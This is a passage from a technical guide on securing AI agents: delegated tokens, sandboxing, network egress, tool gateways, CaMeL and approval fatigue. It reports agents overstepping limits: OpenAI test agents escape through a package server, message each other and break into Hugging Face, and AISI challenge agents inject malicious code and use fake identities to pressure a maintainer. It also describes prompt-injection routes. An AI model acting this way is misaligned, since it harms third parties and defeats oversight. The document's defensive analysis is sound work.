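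The retailer can avoid much of this within its own systems. If one authorisation server issues every token and defines every scope, it can compare the old permissions with the new ones and refuse any exchange that adds permissions. The retailer also has to delete the photo agent's old account, because the server can't narrow access that bypasses it. The courier's agent is harder to control because it belongs to another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries, where no company can impose controls on the whole system. It lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which such controls depend. Until those standards exist, the retailer would do better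 to send the courier a fixed query containing a parcel number than to delegate any of Maria's authority.

### Checks and revocations that come too late

Suppose the agent checks Maria's permissions when her chat begins at 14:00. At 14:05 the fraud team freezes her account, and at 14:10 the agent requests the refund. If her permissions aren't checked again, the refund goes through. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends evaluating each consequential action against the current policy.

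The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, makes it easy to make a related mistake, giving an agent more access than it needs. Otsuka and colleagues report that an agent that authenticates to a server under this protocol implicitly gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. An agent that connects to look up orders may also be able to cancel them. The remedy is for the order system to check the token's scope on every call.

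Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, has a similar weakness. The payment service can verify a common kind of token by checking its digital signature, without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but the service keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Alternatively, the service can ask the authorisation server whether the token is still active, which is called introspection. If it does this for every refund, revocation takes effect at once, but refunds stop whenever the authorisation server is down. That interruption is probably acceptable for a payment, but it may not be for looking up a delivery date.

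A third method is for the authorisation server to notify other services as soon as it withdraws access. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has a protocol for this called CAEP. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a service that receives such a notice to act on it promptly and to stop relying on stored decisions. But subscribing is optional, so a service that never subscribes can comply and still accept the revoked token until it expires.

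Revocation can take longer to take effect when agents are chained. Suppose three authorisation servers issue tokens in turn, each valid for 15 minutes, and only the first learns of a revocation. An agent that exchanges each token just before it expires could keep its access for up to 45 minutes. Requiring every new token to expire no later than the one it replaces reduces the maximum to 15 minutes. As OpenAI points out, revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, and stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, so incident responders have to do both.

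### The state of the standards

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload, a piece of running software like any other, and applies a set of existing standards to it. According to the minutes of *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a June meeting of the IETF's working group on workload identity, the draft's editors thought that people were inventing new protocols because they wrongly believed everything about AI is new, and that the field had to settle identity before it could reason about authorisation.

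At the July meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The working group still adopted it. The IETF's record, last updated on 9 September, shows that a working-group version has replaced the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The new version is still a work in progress, so the retailer should rely more on the established standards it cites, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, than on the draft itself.

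Otsuka and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the editors. They argue that identity systems for people can't be extended to agents, which have no body, run as many identical copies and may behave differently on the same input, and that agents need infrastructure designed from first principles. They identify five gaps:

- No credential can show that an agent's intent is legitimate.
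- Nobody can trace authority reliably through several hand-overs.
- A hijacked or copied agent can present valid credentials.
- Companies govern agents they can't observe. In the poll the survey cites, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average.
- Cryptographic checks may become too expensive across large numbers of agents.

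The survey's case against reusing existing standards is weaker than its list of gaps. Engineers built workload identity for software that companies copy and restart all the time, not for people. The survey itself rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production and reports that the payments company Block runs them together with OAuth. The gap about intent also applies to people. Jonas's staff badge doesn't prove that he is honest, which is one reason the payment service has a cap. The survey's case is stronger on delegation, where a standard format would be useful and doesn't yet exist. Its complaint that the draft's security section read only "TODO Security" is out of date, although the July version mostly refers readers to the security sections of other standards and doesn't separately analyze threats to agents.

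NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate agent identity. The project is meant to produce a practical guide for enterprises, developed in a NIST laboratory with commercially available products, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, but the practical guide has not yet been published.

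For tokens in general, the retailer can already use the final guidelines that NIST (2026) published in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines address government agencies and cloud providers, but a refund agent's tokens need the same protection.

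The IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included a new session on tracing delegation by agents. Afterwards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identifying agents means for the people they act for. In the retailer's case, a log that links every token to Maria's customer number is also a history of her purchases and complaints. Kasselman and colleagues recommend minimizing the personal details in tokens and logging a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself.

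Maria may also have an agent of her own. If she gives her password to an AI assistant and it opens the support chat, the retailer's systems will record its actions as hers. NIST considers customers' agents harder to handle than agents inside a company, because the business has little or no control over them and may be unable to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link such an agent to its user. For now, the retailer has to assume that software may be operating any customer's session, and set account limits that can withstand requests sent at a program's speed.

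## Isolating the agent and the code it runs

Tokens and account limits control only what the retailer's services will do for the agent, not what a program can do on the machine where the agent runs. That machine may also hold passwords and other customers' conversations, and may be connected to the rest of the company's network. Isolation restricts what each program on the machine can reach, so a mistake or an attack does less damage.

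### What the retailer needs to keep apart

Suppose Maria uploads a photo of her cracked kettle, and the photo agent writes a short Python script to zoom in on the crack. The model wrote that script while processing material from a stranger, so nobody can be sure what it will do. If it runs as an ordinary program, it can open every file the harness can, so it should run in a sandbox instead. The software that decodes the photo should also run in a sandbox, even when the agent writes no code, because a malicious file could exploit a flaw in it.

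The agent also needs to be separate from its secrets. A credential broker keeps tokens out of the model's text, but this achieves little if a script can read the same tokens from a configuration file. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, keeps the credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them.

One customer's data can leak into another's session through leftover files, saved notes and caches. If the harness caches the answer to "where is my parcel?" and looks it up only by the question's wording, the next customer to ask will get the first customer's answer. The cached answer has to be tied to the first customer's customer number. For files, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox kept after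 a session ends can carry material from one user to the next.

Agents need isolation too, and current software provides it poorly. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. All four combined trusted and untrusted data in one text for the model, so the output of one tool could influence how the agent used the next. Operating systems dealt with a similar problem decades ago by giving each running program its own memory. Pirch and colleagues propose an equivalent for agents, in which each tool call gets only the data it needs and returns its result through a defined channel.

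A defined channel still carries whatever the sender puts into it. If an attacker submits a photo containing the words "refund approved", an isolated photo agent may pass them on. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the photo agent return only one of a few fixed values, such as "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear".

### Isolation methods and their costs

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and network connections. Other programs use these through requests called system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can take control of the whole machine, so isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

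| Method | What the code shares with the host | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, apart from blocked requests | The whole machine |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it |
| User-space kernel | A smaller part of the kernel | The sandbox's own process, then the host if the attacker finds a second flaw |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the code, and any functions it offers | Whatever that program can reach |
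| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that manages virtual machines | The host and its other virtual machines |

The order is roughly from weakest to strongest, although WebAssembly's place depends heavily on which functions the host makes available.

**Operating-system restrictions.** Linux lets a program permanently give up access to particular files, network ports and system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses these features to build a sandbox for agents on developers' computers. The kernel enforces every rule the developer can state in advance, such as which folders the agent may read. A separate supervisor decides the rest, such as whether a network address is on the approved list, and refuses any request it can't check safely.

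Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a Docker container took about 44 times as long from start to finish. Sandlock did not slow down a database. It also passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which covered forbidden files, unlisted network addresses and memory limits. But Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model, and recommend a small virtual machine when hostile customers share a computer.

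**Containers.** A container packages a program with the files it needs. The host's kernel gives the program a separate view of files, processes and the network, and limits its memory and processor time. The program still runs directly on that kernel, which is why *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) rates containers as weaker isolation than virtual machines.

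The delay comes almost entirely at the start. *AgentBound* (2025) put agents' tool servers into containers, which added roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds at start-up and less than a millisecond per operation afterwards. The total delay depends on how often the agent starts a new container. At Wang and Zheng's speeds, fifty short commands in fifty Docker containers would take about 13 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds in Sandlock. An agent that runs all fifty in one container waits for start-up only once, but anything the first command leaves behind stays in the container for later commands.

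**User-space kernels.** Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, so the agent's code reaches much less of the real kernel. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below a full virtual machine because it depends on the host's operating system. Some programs also fail under gVisor because it doesn't support every system call.

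**WebAssembly.** WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, originally designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the host program gives it. Such programs can start very quickly, but the time varies between them. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) measured start times of 5.6 milliseconds for a program that did nothing and 188 milliseconds for one that processed images. The times differed because their system compiled each program as it loaded.

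WebAssembly also slows down the work itself. Image processing took 149 milliseconds in WebAssembly, compared with 101 in a small virtual machine. On other calculations, *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) found that WebAssembly took 22 to 24% longer than native code. The bigger obstacle for agents is that a developer has to compile each tool to WebAssembly. IronClaw runs some of its tools in a WebAssembly sandbox, but those it reaches through the Model Context Protocol run outside it.

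**Small virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud service Lambda, keeps the boundary simple by emulating very few devices, leaving out USB and graphics hardware, for example. Fiasco and colleagues started a Firecracker machine in about 94 milliseconds, or 30 when they had set up its network connection and other parts beforehand. The program inside hardly affected the start time.

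The overhead rises when a company rents its servers, because a rented server is often already a virtual machine. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which running one virtual machine inside another increased start-up time by 114%. The paper's design avoids the processor's virtualisation features. On rented servers, it cut the estimated time for agent tasks by 24.8% compared with standard small virtual machines, but it was 3.7% slower on a company's own hardware. Giving the standard machines memory in larger blocks nearly eliminated the difference on rented servers, but these blocks wasted an average of 23.3% of memory in tests with a coding agent.

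These figures come from different computers and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. The figures are also small compared with the time it takes to load software. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a sandbox that needed three common Python packages. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

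Snapshots make it practical to give every session a new sandbox, as long as the company takes the snapshot before any customer data enters the sandbox. Some faster systems let several requests share live memory, but Sivaraman and colleagues warn that this can weaken the isolation between requests. For most agents, start-up time is a poor reason to choose a container over a small virtual machine, because good snapshots save far more time than accepting a container's weaker isolation does.

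### Controlling network access

A sandbox with an open network connection can protect the host but still let an agent send customers' data to an outsider. The usual rule is to block all outgoing connections by default and allow only the few destinations the task requires. The refund agent needs to reach the model provider, the order database, the payment service and the email sender.

The list shouldn't consist only of network addresses, because many services can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to contact a legitimate service may be able to reach an attacker's service at the same address. Rules based on domain names are better, but an agent with access to a site where anyone can upload files could still publish the retailer's data there.

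A proxy gives the retailer more control. It receives the agent's web requests, checks them and makes the approved ones on its behalf. It can let the agent read one page but block all uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, though, so the proxy can check these details only if the sandbox is configured to let it decrypt the traffic. The proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including any passwords, so it needs strong protection of its own.

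Pirch and colleagues stress that the same restrictions have to cover every channel, including web browsing, email, messaging apps and shell commands. Otherwise an attacker can use a channel the company forgot to restrict. Of the four agents they studied, only NemoClaw filtered network traffic this broadly. Network filtering can't replace the limit on recipients, because a firewall rule that lets the refund agent use the email service also lets it email anyone.

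Shared internal services are easier to overlook. An agent that writes code often needs software packages that nobody predicted. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Companies therefore often run an internal package server, which downloads software from the internet so that the sandboxes don't have to. This creates a path:

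sandbox → package server → internet

If an agent can make the package server fetch something other than a package, the server becomes a confused deputy, using its own internet access for an agent that has none. If agents can also store files on the server, they can leave messages for one another. The firewall blocks neither, because each connection is permitted. The retailer should therefore map everything the sandbox can reach through a chain of permitted connections, not just the destinations on the sandbox's own list.

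### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a shared package server and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, and went looking for the test answers online. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

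Each test ran in its own container. According to OpenAI's technical report, the containers in the incident had no direct internet access, whereas the Anthropic model that contacted the Philadelphia police did. The containers could reach an internal package server, which had internet access for downloading software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents were supposed to remain isolated from one another in most training and testing.

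| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package server | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team notices forbidden internet access and messages at about this time, but the warning doesn't reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to the security test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
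| 5 July | Responders find that someone has administrator control of the package server | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and resumes security tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | None |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of the package server's credentials | OpenAI investigates and starts to stop the tests |
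| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and contains the affected systems |

The agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The clearest missed opportunity was on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. The repair in early July dealt with the flaws OpenAI had found but left the server connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. Agents found another way through it one day after the tests resumed.

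Host isolation and network isolation need separate attention. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet, but it then reached it through the package server. On 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from a container to the host machine, and then gained control of a cluster of research machines. A small virtual machine would have made the 19 July escape harder, but it wouldn't have closed the path through the package server.

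On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring a small virtual machine for every job in the affected research environment, and at first it blocked all their outgoing connections. It later removed the package server from that environment entirely. Under the new design, untrusted code runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls, so an agent that defeats the sandbox's controls still has to get past the cluster's. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that some of them need for cached web pages. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised job from changing its own network rules.

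The two layers are independent only if they don't rely on the same service. Before the incident, the containers and the firewall were separate controls, but both allowed access to the package server. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because its plan also calls for isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that sandboxes can still reach.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox before the incident. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a way to work out what such tests can establish. They use "sandbox" for any controlled environment that produces evidence about an AI system, and distinguish five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (virtual models linked to real equipment), security sandboxes, trials supervised by a regulator, and sandboxes for agents. They describe each one as

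S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Here U is the system under test, E its environment, B the boundary, C the inputs that testers can vary, M the monitoring, I the means of intervening, A the preserved evidence and R the remaining risk. In OpenAI's case, the boundary (B) included the containers and network rules, the monitoring (M) produced the alert on 27 June, and the means of intervening (I) was the ability to stop the test, which nobody used.

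Singh and colleagues propose fifteen dimensions for judging the evidence, and hold that a claim about safe deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If e₁ to eₙ are the ratings on the dimensions that matter for the claim, then

strength of claim ≤ min(e₁, …, eₙ)

The claim "agents in this sandbox cannot reach the internet" needs evidence about the container, the firewall and every service behind the firewall. Excellent evidence about the container and firewall doesn't compensate for weak evidence about one of those services, such as a package server. Averaging the ratings of the evidence would hide that weakness, so it's better to use the lowest rating, though the ratings still depend on judgement.

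### Airlock: enforcing the rules from another machine

Most agent sandboxes rely on a supervisor, a program that checks requests, holds credentials and writes the log. If the supervisor runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can also change the rules and the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a design that assumes the agent has already taken over the machine.

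Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's main operating system. The agent and its tools run in one, and the supervisor in the other. The agent's machine can't access a disk or the network directly. To open a file or a website, it has to send a request to the supervisor's machine, which checks the request against the user's policy and then carries it out or refuses it. The agent holds only fake credentials. The supervisor replaces them with the real ones when it sends an approved request, so an attacker with full control of the agent's machine still can't copy the real credentials.

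Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with the same agent software in a single virtual machine, running each of 12 tasks six times. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. Connections between the two machines carried 51 to 70% less data per second than connections within one machine, which would matter more for an agent that moves large files. Sending a record of each new secure web connection to an outside ledger before opening the connection added another 4%, bringing the average to 95 seconds.

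The 7% is only a rough estimate. The agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and tasks that mainly used the disk were 4% faster with Airlock, probably by chance. No commercial processor yet had the Arm security features that the design requires, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on a small development board that imitated them in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

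Airlock still has to trust:

- the processor and its firmware, including the parts that Abdollahi and colleagues modified;
- all the software in the supervisor's machine, including its kernel and the programs that check each request;
- the user who writes the policy, and the process that delivers it along with the credentials.

It also doesn't cover physical attacks, attempts to make the system unavailable, or misuse of a service that the policy allows. The last exclusion matters because OpenAI's agents escaped through a service they were allowed to use. If the policy had allowed the same package server, Airlock could have limited the kinds of request and kept a reliable record, but it might not have prevented the escape. Airlock protects the enforcement of a policy very well, but someone still has to decide what the policy should allow.

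### Choosing isolation for two agents

The refund agent doesn't need to write or run code, so the retailer shouldn't give it a shell. Its harness runs the retailer's own software and calls a few fixed tools. Running each chat in a new container with gVisor is a reasonable choice. The extra few milliseconds per connection won't matter to a customer who is waiting for a model to reply, and gVisor can run on rented servers without nested virtualisation. Deleting the container after the chat removes temporary files, but the agent's saved notes are kept in a separate database, which has to check the customer number on every request, as it does for orders.

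The photo agent handles files from strangers and runs scripts that a model has just written, so it should run in a separate small virtual machine for each photo, with no network connection. The harness can pass in the photo and collect the result. Even if all 10,000 daily messages included a photo, starting a machine for each at 94 milliseconds would take about 16 minutes of computer time a day. Nested virtualisation could double that to about half an hour, which is still little.

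Suppose the retailer's programmers also use a coding agent. It runs unfamiliar code all day, much of it from packages written by strangers. Each task should therefore run in its own small virtual machine, with a copy of one code repository and no credentials for the live shop. The finished work should leave the virtual machine as a proposed change, to be checked against the repository's rules and reviewed by a programmer.

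Supplying packages safely is the hard part. The safest arrangement is a package server that holds only approved versions, accepts no uploads from sandboxes and has no internet connection. A separate system that the agent can't contact can download and check new versions. This will sometimes delay legitimate work because agents often need packages that nobody expected, but an hour's delay is better than another route to the internet. The retailer should enforce the network rules both at the sandbox and on a separate firewall. It can also follow Airlock's example without special hardware by putting the proxy and the credential broker on a different machine from the agent.

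Programmers who run the agent on their own Macs can use small virtual machines too, but some products limit what the agent can do. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 usability tests on five of these products, checking what a coding agent could do inside each one. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests did not measure resistance to attack. On a Linux laptop where a virtual machine is impractical, Sandlock can stop a mistaken command from deleting a programmer's files or reading their private keys. It offers much less protection against a package written to exploit the kernel, so unfamiliar packages should run in a virtual machine on a server.

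## Limiting tool use and deciding which actions need approval

Isolation limits which services the refund agent can contact, but not what it asks them to do. For example, the agent needs to reach the payment service, and it can use the same connection to refund one kettle or spend the entire refund budget. An agent's access (everything it is technically able to do) is therefore usually wider than its authority (what somebody has decided it may do).

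In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

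AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. No agent broke out of its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, unlike the containment failure at OpenAI, where agents defeated the controls around them. Faulty task descriptions led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs without that fault. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. The agents only needed to download software, so a rule that allowed downloads but blocked posts, uploads and new accounts would have brought their access much closer to what they were authorized to do.

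### How a tool gateway decides

A tool gateway is ordinary software that applies such rules. It sits between the harness and the tools, and every call the model proposes has to pass through it. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system, where programs have to ask the kernel for access to the disk. The model is the untrusted user in their comparison. *Agentao* (2026), a design for agent harnesses, writes the decision as a function

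D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

where T stands for the tools, A for the arguments of the call, Σ for the current state (such as the total refunded today) and P for the policy. "Prompt" means holding the call until a person decides.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway sends the details of each call, including the agent, user, tool and arguments, to a separate policy engine. The retailer can then change a rule in one place instead of in every tool. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, lists several languages for writing the rules, including Rego and Cedar.

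The refund agent's policy could have six rules:

1. Look up an order only if it belongs to the customer who has signed in.
2. Refund an order only if the order database shows a delivery in the past 30 days and no earlier refund.
3. Pay only the card used for the purchase. The refund tool has no field for any other account.
4. Refuse any refund above the price of the order, and hold any refund above €100 for staff.
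5. Hold any refund that would take the day's total above €5,000.
6. Send only approved plain-text templates, and only to the address on the customer's account.

The gateway refuses any call that no rule allows. If two rules conflict, it applies the stricter one.

Suppose the agent requests €35 for Maria's kettle when the day's refunds stand at €4,940. The order is hers, it arrived last week, nobody has refunded it and the new total would be €4,975, so the gateway allows the call. If another €35 request arrives at the same instant, a badly written gateway could check both against €4,940 and allow both, bringing the total to €5,010. The payment service, which keeps the total, should therefore reserve each amount before it checks the next request. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which also helps if a program bypasses the gateway.

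The facts a rule relies on must come from a source an attacker can't write to. Rule 2 uses the delivery record, not the customer's description of the delivery. *ToolFence* (2026) applies the same idea to each argument of a tool call. Some arguments have values fixed in advance, some must come from a particular field in an earlier tool's result, and the agent may choose the rest. Maria fixes the order number by selecting it before the chat, the card comes from the order record, and the model can choose which apology template to send.

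Longer policies are harder to turn into rules. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks every tool that changes data until facts confirmed by other tools satisfy the policy, but a model judges whether they do. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model only beforehand, to convert a written policy into fixed rules. The conversion took 40 model calls for each version of the policy, and each decision then took about 3 microseconds. Using a model to check each action instead took 347 calls over 250 simulated tasks, with no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed. The retailer can write its six rules by hand, but a bank with a 50-page refund policy might want a model to draft the rules, followed by a careful check.

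A dishonest customer can still get a refund for an undamaged kettle, as happens with human staff, but only once per order.

### Tools that change or combine badly

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server sends the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. The harness adds these descriptions to the model's input, and the model uses them to decide which tools to call. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the model, and the server's owner can change the description after the retailer has approved the tool.

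*ToolFence* deals with this by keeping two lists. The model sees a catalogue that may include a supplier's own descriptions, while the software that checks calls uses a separate list of reviewed tools, their arguments and their effects. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway records a hash of each approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The hash stays the same if the server starts doing something different behind the same description. The gateway can also require signed software on servers that the retailer runs itself, but for a supplier's server it has to rely on other limits, such as which destinations the server can reach.

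OpenAI recommends keeping a register of approved tools that lists each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it, with a quick way to switch the tool off. The owner can treat a changed hash as a sign that the tool needs a new review. OpenAI also advises reviewing tools in combination, since tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

Suppose the retailer adds a tool for updating customers' contact details. Updating an email address and emailing an order summary to the address on the account are both reasonable things for a support agent to do. Together, though, they let an attacker send a message that gets the agent to change the address and then email the summary to it. The gateway could hold emails containing personal data for a day after any change of address. A tool for correcting delivery records would be worse, because the agent could use it to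 change the records that rule 2 relies on.

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tools, so the refund agent's three tools make 3 pairs, and twelve tools would make 66. This rapid growth is a good reason to remove tools the agent rarely uses.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A gateway judges a call after the model has read whatever led to it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose Jonas, the support worker, asks an agent to send Maria a summary of the courier's latest reply:

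1. A planning model sees Jonas's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the courier's email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the reply, summarises it and emails the summary to Maria.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the reply and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same restrictions as the reply.
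4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their labels against the policy, and allows or blocks the call. The policy might require the recipient's address to come from the customer database.

Hostile instructions in the courier's email can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. The labels protect against a different attack, in which the steps are right but the data is wrong. If the program took Maria's address from the email, for example, an attacker could supply a false one, and the policy would have to catch it.

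CaMeL suits Jonas's agent better than the refund agent because it treats the user's request as trusted. The retailer can't let a customer's message determine the plan for a refund, so it would have to write the plan itself. That plan would contain a branch such as "if the photo shows damage, issue the refund", and hostile text could still influence which branch the program takes. CaMeL would keep the agent to the retailer's procedure, but the retailer would still need the cap on the refund budget.

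In a test on AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may partly explain its low completion rate. CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task.

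CaMeL reduces usefulness less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle data it hasn't seen.

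Attacks also succeed less often against stronger models without CaMeL. In a second test with 949 attacks per model, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to the model might do better. CaMeL protects the plan without having to recognise an attack, so it is most worth using where one successful attack would be serious and irreversible.

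Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent included text from a database in its instructions to a messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as trusted and emailed private data to an outsider. Their version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, while 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. Multi-CaMeL lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

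CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before any computer is isolated. Ordinary CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the isolation step, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model to help it repair the plan. It simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

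*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans have to be long because they must cover what might appear on the screen. On 17 tasks, running the models cost $5.40 with CaMeL alone and $11.57 with one consistency check added.

### When to ask a person

Rules 4 and 5 send some refunds to staff, which helps only if staff examine them, and people who approve an agent's actions all day often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

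Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 commands that the model missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was arguing for fewer approval requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so careful engineers might do better. But the decline over a session fits fatigue, and people's settings for these tools support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost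 anything.

The retailer should therefore hold few actions for approval. If the agent issues 140 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes a person nearly five hours. If ten exceed €100, checking only those takes 20 minutes. The strongest candidates for approval are actions that are expensive or hard to undo and that depend on facts software can't check. If an action should never happen, such as sending one customer's address to another, the gateway should block it rather than hold it for approval.

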